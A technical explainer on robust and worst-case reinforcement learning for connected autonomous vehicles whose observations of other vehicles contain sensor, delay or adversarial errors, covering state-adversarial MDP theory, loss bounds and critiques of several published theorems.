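# Worst-Case Q-Learning and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles with Uncertain Observations of Other Vehicles

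## Autonomous vehicles that plan with uncertain observations of other vehicles

An autonomous vehicle chooses its movements using information about nearby vehicles, mainly their positions and speeds. Some of this information comes from its own sensors, and a connected and automated vehicle (CAV) also receives data by radio from other vehicles and roadside equipment. One way to train such a vehicle is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the incoming data as correct, while robust reinforcement learning trains the vehicle to do well even when the data contain the most harmful errors within a stated bound.

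*Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the driving simulator CARLA in which two connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) cross an intersection while two human-driven vehicles (HDVs) run the red light. The HDVs neither communicate nor coordinate with the CAVs. In one run, the CAVs avoid both HDVs. In another, the CAVs receive a false position for one HDV, so the intersection looks free of HDVs, and the second CAV collides with one. In the harshest of these tests, the reported positions were off by up to about 11 metres, more than two car lengths.

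### Where the errors come from

Some observation error comes from the sensors. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), which simulates a 5 km highway where half the vehicles are CAVs, models this error in a standard way. Each sensor delivers a measurement every 100 milliseconds, and each measured position and velocity equals the true value plus a random error that averages zero. A vehicle that is out of the sensor's range or hidden behind another vehicle produces no measurement.

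State estimation adds its own errors. A Kalman filter tracks a moving object by combining each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, but when the object is first detected, there are no earlier measurements to predict from. When a CAV shares other vehicles' positions, it reports them relative to itself, and the receiver converts them to map positions using the sender's satellite fix. If that fix is two metres off, the map position of every vehicle in the message shifts by two metres.

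More data can therefore make a vehicle's picture of the surrounding traffic less accurate. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) found that the position error grew in every scenario as the share of CAVs on the road rose, although more sharing can also make a vehicle aware of more of its neighbours. The rate of "ghost objects", detections that match no real vehicle or lie more than five metres from the one they match, grew as well. For correctly matched vehicles, the median error stayed below one metre even with noisy sensors. However, this median leaves out the errors that cause trouble at the intersection, because a match only counts as correct if its error is under five metres.

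Delay also makes observations of other vehicles uncertain. Under an older plan of the U.S. Department of Transportation, vehicles would broadcast their location, direction and speed up to ten times a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h) covers 1.25 metres between messages. *mmCooper* (2025), a method for combining several vehicles' perception, was tested with delays of 200 and 400 milliseconds, in which the same car would cover 2.5 and 5 metres, and with position noise whose standard deviation was 0.2 or 0.4 metres. Detection got worse as either increased. At that speed and those settings, the delay causes a larger position error than the noise if the receiver does not extrapolate. *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) measures the latency between its own small-scale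 vehicles and models the neighbours' data as both delayed and asynchronous.

*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) found that latency mostly makes a cooperative perception system miss vehicles, whereas an error in the sender's position and heading mostly makes it misplace them. Both faults significantly increased the automated vehicle's driving violations, and the study traces one collision to each.

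Finally, someone may tamper with the data. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists interference with an autonomous vehicle's camera or LiDAR (laser ranging) input among the dangers. An attacker could also tamper with data sent over a radio channel.

For a planner, how an error behaves over time matters at least as much as its source. Random noise takes a new value at every step. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, errors fall uniformly between −2 and 2 metres. The average of ten such independent errors has a standard deviation of about 0.4 metres, so a filter removes much of the problem within a second. A persistent bias shifts every observation in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Their harsher tests use this kind of error, applying a base offset with small variations around it either to all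 vehicles for a stretch of time or to chosen vehicles for the whole run.

An adversarial error is one that an opponent picks to do the most harm to a particular vehicle. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. Each true state $s$ has a perturbation set $B(s)$ of all the observations that the adversary may show in place of $s$, usually those within the sensor's error bound. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one of them, $\nu(s)\in B(s)$. It need not be a real attacker and can represent the worst measurement error that the sensor could make. By this definition, the offsets in the intersection tests are large biases and not adversarial errors, because the experimenters drew them without considering what would harm the vehicle most. Citing earlier work, *What is the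 Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) notes that adversarial errors generally do more damage than random noise.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$. The learner, or agent, takes an action $a$, receives a number $r$ as its reward, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The agent's aim is to maximize the return, the discounted sum of rewards

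$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value in the intersection study, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is a neural network. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under the policy, and its Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the Q-function at one step to the Q-function at the next:

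$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\Big].$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a CAV approaches an intersection as an HDV runs the light. Braking gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state with value 50, so its Q-value is $2+0.99\times50=51.5$. Accelerating gives a reward of 10 but leads to a crash with value −200, so its Q-value is −188. Without the HDV, accelerating would lead to a state with value 60 and have a Q-value of 69.4, while braking would still have 51.5. The best action has the highest Q-value, so the CAV should brake if the HDV is there and accelerate if it isn't.

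The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it must estimate $Q$ from experience. In Q-learning, each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The worst-case Q-function is a variation on $Q$ in which errors in later observations lower the policy's return as much as the error bound allows.

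Many algorithms train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values. The advantage, $\hat A$, is the return that followed an action minus the critic's estimate for the state, so it measures how much better the action turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely.

Updates of this type can overshoot, since one lucky batch of experience may push the policy a long way. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the step. It takes the ratio $\rho$ between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximizes the average of

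$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, for example, the objective stops rising once a good action is 20% more likely than it was before the update.

### Several vehicles that learn together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn and act in one environment. Researchers apply it to connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) at merges, lane changes, intersections and roundabouts. According to *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), they do so because the resulting policies run fast, scale with the number of vehicles and can learn cooperative behaviour without hand design. The paper also acknowledges that a penalty for collisions reduces their number but does not rule them out.

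With several agents, each one's reward depends on what all of them do. A single policy could command every vehicle, but the number of joint commands grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so three vehicles with seven actions each have 343. If each vehicle learns alone instead, its environment keeps changing as the others learn, and training may become unstable. The usual compromise is centralized training with decentralized execution, in which a critic may use information from all the agents during training, and each agent acts on its own observation afterward.

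Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives each agent a policy network that takes a local observation, and trains it with a separate value network that takes the global state. The value network is used only to make training less noisy, and the deployed agent doesn't need it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) established MAPPO's reputation by showing that it matched or beat more elaborate methods on most tasks in four sets of cooperative games. How much the global state helps depends on the task. In the StarCraft combat scenarios, a version of PPO whose value networks took only local observations did about as well as MAPPO. In Hanabi, a card game with incomplete information, MAPPO averaged 23.04 points with five players, compared with 20.75 for the local version.

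In *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that centralized training scales poorly and needs global information that is hard to get outside a simulator. They use decentralized training instead, in which vehicles exchange samples with neighbours in radio range. The objection about global information is weaker for vehicles that learn in simulation, because the simulator has the true position of every car and can pass it to the critic.

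MAPPO does not account for errors in the observations, so it is the natural baseline for robust methods. Here, "non-robust training" means training with an algorithm like MAPPO that has no added term for observation error.

### The driving problem

Zhang and colleagues set up the problem as follows. A CAV knows its own location, velocity, acceleration and lane exactly. From neighbouring CAVs it receives the same four items, and for HDVs it has only location and velocity, which it measures itself or gets from other CAVs or the roadside. What it receives about any other vehicle, connected or not, may contain a bounded error along that vehicle's direction of travel:

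$$\tilde l_x=l_x+e_l,\qquad \tilde v_x=v_x+e_v .$$

(The paper calls this whole bundle the agent's state. Since part of it may be false, "observation" is the better word.)

These assumptions leave out some of the faults described above. Errors are never sideways, so no car can appear in the wrong lane, although a satellite fix two metres off to the side would put it there. No reports are lost, and no nonexistent cars are reported. A CAV's measurement of its own position is also always correct, which excludes the example Zhang, Chen and colleagues use to introduce the subject, in which a car hits a wall because of an error in its own GPS position.

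The policy picks from a short list of manoeuvres and leaves steering and pedal control to a lower-level controller:

- keep the current lane and speed
- change to the left lane
- change to the right lane
- brake, with a brake value between 0 and 0.5
- stay in the lane and apply throttle from one of $k$ equal intervals between 0 and 1

The experiments use $k=3$, which gives seven actions. Before the vehicle acts, a safety shield removes any action that fails a test based on a control barrier function, which is non-negative as long as the vehicle is safe. If no action passes, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

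The reward for agent $i$ adds up three terms over all CAVs $j$:

$$r_i=\sum_j \mu^v_{i,j}\lVert v_j\rVert_2+\sum_j\mu^l_{i,j}\lVert l_j-d_j\rVert_2+\sum_j\mu^s_{i,j}\,r^s_j .$$

The first term rewards speed. The second depends on the distance between the vehicle's location $l_j$ and its destination $d_j$. The third, the safety reward, penalizes collisions and emergency stops. All the weights equal one divided by the number of CAVs, so every vehicle receives the same reward and has no incentive to gain time at another's expense.

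The sign of the second term is probably a mistake. The weights are non-negative, so the printed formula rewards a vehicle for being far from its destination. The text, however, describes a reward for reaching the destination, and Smith and colleagues, whose group overlaps with this one, describe the corresponding term in their own reward as goal progress. The results also suggest a mistake. In highway tests, the robust method had returns of around −350 without any collisions, and under the printed formula only the penalty for emergency stops could have made those returns negative. Anyone reproducing the work should still check the sign before training.

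### Wrong observations, wrong models and missing information

An observation error changes the agent's input but not the true state of the environment. If the observation places the HDV that runs the red light ten metres too far back, the HDV still arrives at the same time. In the notation of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the agent acts on $\nu(s)$, while the next state follows from the true state $s$.

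A CAV can also have a wrong model of how other drivers behave, even when its observations are accurate. Suppose it sees exactly where an HDV is, but its training led it to act as though drivers slow down when a CAV enters the intersection. It will then plan incorrectly if this driver speeds up. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Kaiqing Zhang, Tao Sun and colleagues (2020) give the example of city traffic, where no self-driving car knows exactly what the other cars are trying to achieve or how all the cars' actions together will change the traffic. They plan for the worst case in a set of possible rewards and transition probabilities. Wen and colleagues address a related problem, in which vehicles learn a model of traffic from limited data and its errors accumulate as they predict further ahead.

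Observation errors and changes in other vehicles' behaviour can occur together in an experiment. In the highway scenario of Zhang and colleagues, the HDVs hold their lanes at 8 to 10 metres per second during training, but in the tests the middle HDV suddenly brakes to 3 or 4 metres per second. The tests also add observation errors, so a collision could come from either change or from both.

Partial observability means that the agent lacks some information, as when a lorry hides a car that is about to cross and the vehicle gets no sensor reading or message about it. The standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process, assigns each state fixed probabilities for what the agent will observe, so an agent with a memory can learn how far to trust its sensors. An adversary does not fit this description because its choice changes with the agent's policy. Han and colleagues prove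 that, for several agents, fixing the adversary's strategy turns the problem into an ordinary partially observable one. On that reading, the random errors and fixed offsets in the intersection tests are a form of partial observability, even though the method being tested is designed to handle something worse.

### How an error about another car reverses the best action

Suppose a CAV and an HDV are each 20 metres from the point where their paths cross, both travelling at 10 metres per second. They will arrive together in two seconds, so the CAV should brake. An offset like those in the harsher tests, where the velocity error is half the position error, can make it look right to keep going, whether the errors are negative or positive. With errors of −10 metres and −5 metres per second, the HDV appears 30 metres away at 5 metres per second and seems due to cross in six seconds, well after the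 CAV. With the signs reversed, it appears 10 metres away at 15 metres per second and seems due to cross in 0.7 seconds, well before the CAV.

Observation errors can also make the CAV brake unnecessarily. If an HDV is 30 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second, errors of +10 metres and +5 metres per second make it look the same as the one on a collision course, so the CAV brakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an extreme example in a toy environment with three states. The adversary shows the first state as the second, and the other two as the first. The policy that would be optimal with correct observations then takes the wrong action in every state and earns no reward, while a random policy is unaffected by the adversary and still earns some.

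A policy that depends only on the current observation must respond in the same way to a dangerous state and a harmless one if both can produce the same report. With the Q-values from the earlier example, accelerating is worth 69.4 if the report of a clear intersection is true and −188 if it is false, while braking is worth 51.5 in either case. Braking therefore has the better worst case, but it has the better average only if such reports are false more than about 7% of the time. Below that rate, a vehicle that plans for the worst case does worse on average than one that trusts its observations, because it gives up 17.9 units of return at every intersection that is actually clear.

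## What has been proved about decisions made on perturbed observations

A drive involves hundreds of decisions, unlike the intersection example, which had only one. An error that does little harm now can lead the vehicle into a state where the next error does much more. This is usually modeled as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues defined by adding the perturbation sets $B(s)$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. At every time step, the adversary sees the true state $s$ and picks the observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent sees only $\nu(s)$ when it chooses an action, but the reward and the next state still depend on $s$ and the action.

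In the main theorems, the adversary and the agent are both memoryless. The adversary always shows the same observation in the same state, and the agent's action probabilities depend only on the current observation.

### The worst-case value of a fixed policy

Take a policy that has finished training and no longer changes. Its worst-case value $\tilde V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the adversary does as much harm as the perturbation sets allow, now and at every later step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that it satisfies a Bellman equation:

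$$\tilde V^\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The minimum at the front is the only change from the ordinary equation. For each observation $\hat s$ the adversary could show, the sums give the expected result of acting in the true state as the policy would after seeing $\hat s$. Because the sums include later worst-case values, the best adversary may pass up a small harm now to cause a larger one later.

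The Q-values from the intersection example illustrate the effect of the minimum. Suppose the adversary can report the intersection as clear or occupied regardless of the truth, and the policy accelerates when the report is "clear" and brakes otherwise. The adversary then reports "clear" when the HDV is present, which gives the policy a value of −188, and "occupied" when the HDV is absent, which gives it a value of 51.5.

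For a small problem, the equation is easy to solve. An algorithm starts with any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, a property called contraction, so the guesses converge to the true worst-case values. With $\gamma=0.99$, 69 rounds are enough to halve the error.

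The adversary's side of the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its actions are the observations it may show, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and its transition probabilities are

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

When the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is a Markov decision process. By the standard theory of these processes, a best adversary exists and can be deterministic. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also be used to train an adversary.

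The agent's problem is harder than the adversary's. The adversary can choose its best move for each state separately, but the agent may receive the same observation in several states, so changing its response to that observation may help in one state and hurt in another.

### Why there may be no best policy

A one-step example is enough to show the difficulty. A threat comes from the left or the right, and the agent earns 1 for taking the action that matches it and 0 otherwise. The adversary may report either side. The worst-case values of some simple policies are:

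| Policy | Threat from the left | Threat from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 0 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the observation | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always choose left | 1 | 0 |
| Always choose right | 0 | 1 |

Any policy is described by the probability $p$ of choosing left after a report of "left" and the probability $q$ of choosing left after a report of "right". Its worst-case value is $\min(p,q)$ if the threat comes from the left and $1-\max(p,q)$ if it comes from the right. These two values add up to $1-|p-q|$, which is at most 1. A policy that was best in both states would need a value of 1 in each, so no such policy exists.

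An agent does best here by setting $p=q$, which means ignoring the observation. It must still choose how to divide a total of 1 between the two states, and the SA-MDP does not determine that choice.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with many time steps, using the three-state environment from the previous section. The agent earns 1 by moving on from the first state or by staying in either of the other two. The adversary can make any state look like any other. With $\gamma=0.99$, the adversary cuts the value of the ordinary optimal policy from 100 to 0 in every state, while a policy that chooses between moving and staying by coin flip keeps its value of 50. Always staying is worth 0 in the first state and 100 in the others, and always moving is worth about 33 in each. The remaining deterministic policies are worth 0 under attack.

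Two theorems follow from this environment. First, no deterministic policy matches the coin flip in all three states, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one. Second, no policy, even a random one, is best in every state. A policy is worth 100 in the second state only if it stays regardless of what it observes, and it is then worth 0 in the first state.

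An adversary with limited power can do this whenever two states that call for different actions share a possible observation. In the previous section, an error of 10 metres and 5 metres per second made an HDV on a collision course look like a harmless one. Half that error is enough to make the two indistinguishable, because the adversary can show both as an HDV 25 metres away at 7.5 metres per second.

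### How much return a policy can lose

Although a best policy may not exist, it is possible to limit how much a given policy loses. The limit depends on how far observation errors can change the policy's action probabilities. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures that change. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Zhang, Chen and colleagues state the bound as

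$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward.

The printed constant is slightly too small, as an example with $\gamma=0.5$ and two states shows. In the good state, the first action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while the second gives −1 and leads to a bad state where the reward is −1 forever. The policy always takes the first action when it observes the good state, but takes the second with probability 0.01 when it observes the bad state. If the adversary shows the good state as the bad one, the policy's value in the good state falls from 2 to about 1.921. The loss is 0.079, but the formula gives a bound of 0.06.

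Replacing the 1 in the brackets with $1/(1-\gamma)$ corrects the bound and gives $\alpha=2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. At any one step, the best and worst actions differ in value by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the expected harm from misleading the policy at that step is at most $D_{TV}$ times this difference. Summing the discounted harm over all steps gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ the two constants differ by only 1%, so the correction hardly matters in practice.

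The size of the constant matters much more. No policy can lose more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, because all returns lie within that range. The bound therefore adds information only when $D_{TV}$ is below $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for the discount factor in the CARLA study. If an error changes the vehicle's choice of action more than 1% of the time, the bound is no longer useful. The threshold is this low because the return covers roughly 100 steps at that discount factor, and in the worst case one wrong action causes a crash.

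For a policy that always takes its top-ranked action, $D_{TV}$ is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if no permitted error changes the action. For a policy that draws a continuous control from a normal distribution, Zhang, Chen and colleagues bound $D_{TV}$ by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. If errors shift only the mean, this bound on $D_{TV}$ stays below 0.01 when the shift is less than 2% of the standard deviation.

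Few trained policies would pass such a test, and the authors use the theorem mainly as a reason to penalize changes in the action distribution during training. This is sensible, but a smaller penalty term after training doesn't guarantee robustness. The bound also only compares a policy's performance under the adversary with its own performance without one. A vehicle that always brakes has $D_{TV}=0$ and loses nothing to the adversary, even though it never reaches its destination.

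### Several agents, each with its own adversary

With several vehicles, adversaries can give each one a different observation of the same traffic. Han and colleagues model this as a state-adversarial Markov game, in which all agents share one reward and each has an adversary that sees the true state. If the agents' policies are fixed, a best joint adversary still exists, because the adversaries can act as a single player solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

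A best joint policy for the agents need not exist. Han and colleagues prove this with a game of two agents, two actions and two states. In state 1 the agents earn 1 if they choose the same action, and in state 2 they earn 1 if they choose different ones. Choosing the same action moves the game to the other state, and choosing different actions leaves it where it is. The adversaries may show either state. With $\gamma=0.99$:

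- If the agents always choose different actions, they get 0 from state 1 and 100 from state 2.
- If they always choose the same action, they get about 50.25 and 49.75.
- If both flip coins, they get 50 from each.

Getting 100 from state 2 requires the agents to choose different actions whatever they observe, which leaves them with nothing in state 1.

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium rather than a best policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Han and colleagues define a robust version that includes the adversaries. It requires that, in every state, no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy, and no adversary can lower that return by changing only its own. They prove that each state, considered separately, has such an equilibrium. However, the equilibria for different states may require different responses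 to the same observation.

Their theorem that a robust equilibrium need not exist is correct, but the game they use to prove it appears to have one. The game has the same rewards as the one above, but choosing the same action always leads to state 1 and choosing different actions always leads to state 2. If both agents flip a coin in each state, their policies satisfy the definition of a robust equilibrium. When one agent flips a coin, the other matches it half the time whatever it does, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy, and the adversaries have nothing to exploit. This contradicts the proof's claim that an equilibrium requires the agents to match with certainty in state 1 and differ with certainty in state 2.

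The one-step example gives a valid proof that an equilibrium may not exist, even with only one agent. Suppose an equilibrium existed. When the threat comes from the left, the agent could switch to "always left" and earn 1, so the equilibrium must give the agent 1 in that state. By the same reasoning, the agent must also get 1 when the threat comes from the right. Since the adversary cannot lower either value at an equilibrium, the agent's policy would have a worst-case value of 1 in both states, but no policy does.

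Han and colleagues therefore propose another goal, the robust agent policy. It maximizes the worst-case value averaged over the states in which the game might start:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,\tilde V^\pi(s_0).$$

A policy that achieves this maximum always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The proof shows that small changes in the policies produce small changes in the return, so the worst-case return over all adversaries varies continuously with the agents' policy. The set of possible policies is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum.

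The definition takes the worst case over observations but only the average over starting states, so a rare danger can have little effect on the robust agent policy. At the intersection where the adversary can report "clear" or "occupied" at will, suppose an HDV runs the light in 5% of the starting states. Always accelerating has an average worst-case value of $0.95\times69.4+0.05\times(-188)$, or about 56.5, and always braking has 51.5, so the robust agent policy is to always accelerate. It switches to braking only when an HDV runs the light in more than about 7% of the starting states. A designer who wants the vehicle to brake must raise the collision penalty or give dangerous starting states more weight.

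### When a robust equilibrium exists

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, keep the equilibrium as the goal and look for conditions that guarantee one. They prefer it because maximizing a single worst-case return makes sense only when the agents share an interest, whereas an equilibrium can also describe agents with different rewards. In their model, adversary $i$ picks an action $b^i$, and a fixed function $f$ turns the true state into the observation $f(s,b^i)$. Their robust equilibrium is essentially the one that Han and colleagues define. They state that it exists under five assumptions:

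- Rewards are bounded.
- The sets of states, agent actions and adversary actions are finite.
- Rewards and transition probabilities don't change over time.
- For each fixed state $s$, the function $f(s,\cdot)$ is a bijection, so each adversary action produces a different observation and together they produce all of them.
- All agents share one reward function.

The shared reward brings back the restriction the authors wanted to avoid. They need it for the proof, which treats the agents as one player and the adversaries as its opponent in a zero-sum game. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) also describes the result as conditional on this equivalence.

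Two papers from largely the same group thus reach conclusions that seem contradictory. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the bijection. They read the existence result as covering adversaries whose policy maps true states to observations one to one, and they prove that if such a mapping is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov game, because the adversary has only renamed the states. If it always swaps left and right, for instance, the agent can learn to swap them back and earn 1 every time. On this reading, the theorems are about different games, since equilibria fail to exist in games where the adversary can make two different states look the same.

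The assumption as He and colleagues word it is weaker than that and doesn't remove the conflict. It restricts the observations available within one state but lets the adversary show the same observation in two states. The one-step example satisfies it, since in either state the adversary has one action that leaves the report alone and one that changes it. If the threat stays on the same side and the game repeats, the example also satisfies the other four assumptions but still has no robust equilibrium. He and colleagues write that under their assumption a deterministic adversary permutes the states. But an adversary that reports "left" truthfully and changes "right" to "left" reports "left" in both states, which is not a permutation.

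He and colleagues prove that their Bellman equation has a unique solution. In the repeated example with $\gamma=0.99$, that solution is 100 in each state, because always choosing left earns 100 in one state and always choosing right earns 100 in the other, but no single policy earns 100 in both. The existence theorem is therefore safe to rely on when the observation mapping is fixed and one to one, or when someone can exhibit the equilibrium directly.

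### Convergence of robust multi-agent Q-learning

He and colleagues also give a learning rule for the equilibrium. Each agent keeps a table $q^i(s,a,b)$ of values for every state, joint action $a$ of the agents and joint action $b$ of the adversaries. After each step it makes the update

$$q^i(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,q^i(s,a,b)+\alpha_t\Big[r^i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\sum_{b'}\pi_*(a'\mid\tilde s')\,\rho_*(b'\mid s')\,q^i(s',a',b')\Big],$$

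where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $\tilde s'$ the perturbed observation of the next state. Ordinary Q-learning would use the value of the best next action. Here the agents' policy $\pi_*$ and the adversaries' policy $\rho_*$ come from an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the current table entries, so the algorithm has to solve a game at every update.

The authors prove that the tables converge with probability 1 to the solution of the Bellman equation under three conditions. The agents must visit every combination of state and actions infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, which normally means that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, though the paper states only a condition on the squares. The game must also have an equilibrium at every update.

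They check this on a small game much like those above. Two players earn 1 for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other, and the state changes only when they succeed. Both players choosing by coin flip is a robust equilibrium with a value of 50. The table values had stabilized after about 7,000 training steps, and the discounted returns were 49.99. This confirms that the rule works in a case with 32 table entries per agent and a known answer.

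In the same game, players with correct observations can succeed at every step and earn 100, twice as much as the robust equilibrium. In one such policy, player 1 always takes the same action and player 2 responds to the state, so the pair fails only when player 2's observation is wrong. If the adversary changes that observation with probability $x$, the return is $100(1-x)$, so the robust policy is better only when more than half of player 2's observations are wrong. He and colleagues tested "strong" adversaries, which change the observation more often than not, and found that the robust policy kept its return while the others lost theirs. The calculation explains that result and implies that the non-robust policy would have earned more against adversaries that change the observation less than half the time.

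The rule doesn't scale to traffic. With $N$ agents, the tables need $N|S||A|^N|B|^N$ entries, where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of actions available to one agent and one adversary. For three vehicles with seven actions each, and ten possible perturbations per vehicle, that is about a million entries for every traffic state. Computing an equilibrium is also hard in general, even for single-step games. According to the paper, the rule is unlikely to be used in large applications. The paper offers an actor-critic version for those, but the convergence proof does not apply to that version.

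### Optimality and robustness

Robust policies don't have to give up return everywhere. If, for every observation, a single action is optimal in all the true states that could have produced it, then a policy that takes those actions is optimal in every state, whatever the adversary shows. For example, a two-metre error in the position of a distant car on an otherwise empty road may well leave the optimal action unchanged. Optimality and robustness conflict only where states that need different actions share an observation, and in earlier states from which the vehicle may reach them.

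At such a point, an agent without memory has to choose which state its action should suit, as the CAV did at the intersection. He and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off between average and worst-case performance, also seen in robust optimization. They note that robust policies may perform relatively poorly when there is no error.

A larger perturbation set makes the trade-off worse. Adding observations to $B(s)$ gives the adversary more options, so the worst-case value of any policy stays the same or falls. More states can also produce the same observation. If any state can look like any other, the agent might as well ignore its sensors, as in the one-step example. An overly cautious error bound can therefore make a vehicle worse at responding to real danger.

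Memory can reduce the conflict. A car can't jump ten metres between two messages, so a vehicle that remembers earlier reports can rule out some of the states that could have produced an ambiguous report. The non-existence results in this section concern memoryless policies, although memory doesn't help in the one-step example, which has no earlier observations. He and colleagues extend their equilibrium to policies that use a fixed number of recent observations, but the extension keeps the original assumptions, so the problem with the bijection remains.

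### Lower bounds on return

A policy's measured average return under a simulated attack is an upper bound on its worst-case value, apart from sampling error, because a stronger attack might reduce the return further. A guarantee needs a lower bound, which the average return cannot fall below under any permitted error. Weak attacks can make a policy look much safer than it is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that attacks guided by the critic from the agent's own training, a common choice, are often not the strongest available.

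The repaired loss bound gives one kind of lower bound:

$$\tilde V^\pi(s)\ \ge\ V^\pi(s)-\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

The bound is valid but usually very loose in driving, because $R_{\max}$ includes the collision penalty. With a penalty of 200, $\gamma=0.99$ and a change in action probabilities of 0.001, the bound on the loss is 4,000, but the values in the intersection example only range from −200 to 69.4.

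The worst-case Bellman equation gives a much tighter bound when the state space is small and its transition probabilities are known. If the repeated calculation starts from the lowest conceivable return, $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, in every state, the values rise each round without ever passing the true worst-case values, so stopping at any point gives a valid lower bound. The bound also stays valid if the minimum over observations is replaced with a lower value. This helps with neural networks, where the exact minimum is difficult to find but convex relaxations can bound the network's output over the whole perturbation set.

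Another approach is to certify actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that treats a network's choice among discrete actions as a classification and applies methods that prove a classification can't change within a given error. If the proof succeeds in every state the vehicle can reach, such errors in its observations don't affect its behaviour, and the worst-case return equals the return without errors. Where the proof fails, the method doesn't measure how much worse a different action would be, so it doesn't distinguish braking slightly too early from driving into another car.

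### Assumptions that driving breaks

The existence and convergence results above assume finitely many states, but positions and speeds are continuous. Dividing them into a grid makes the number of states finite but very large. If each of four vehicles has 100 possible positions and 20 possible speeds, there are $2000^4$ joint states, or 16 trillion. He and colleagues list continuous states as an open problem and warn that a grid may lose information that matters once an adversary perturbs the observations.

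The guarantee also requires knowing the perturbation sets. Real errors have no fixed limit, and a bound on position and speed error doesn't cover the missed vehicles and ghost objects described earlier. If the true error exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer applies. A memoryless adversary that sees only the current state also cannot represent delay, because a late message describes an earlier state. Including recent history in the state fixes this but makes the state space even larger.

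The theorems also assume exact values. A neural critic estimates these values from samples, and its estimate of the worst-case value may be too high or too low. A learned worst-case Q-function can still be useful in training, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound on the return.

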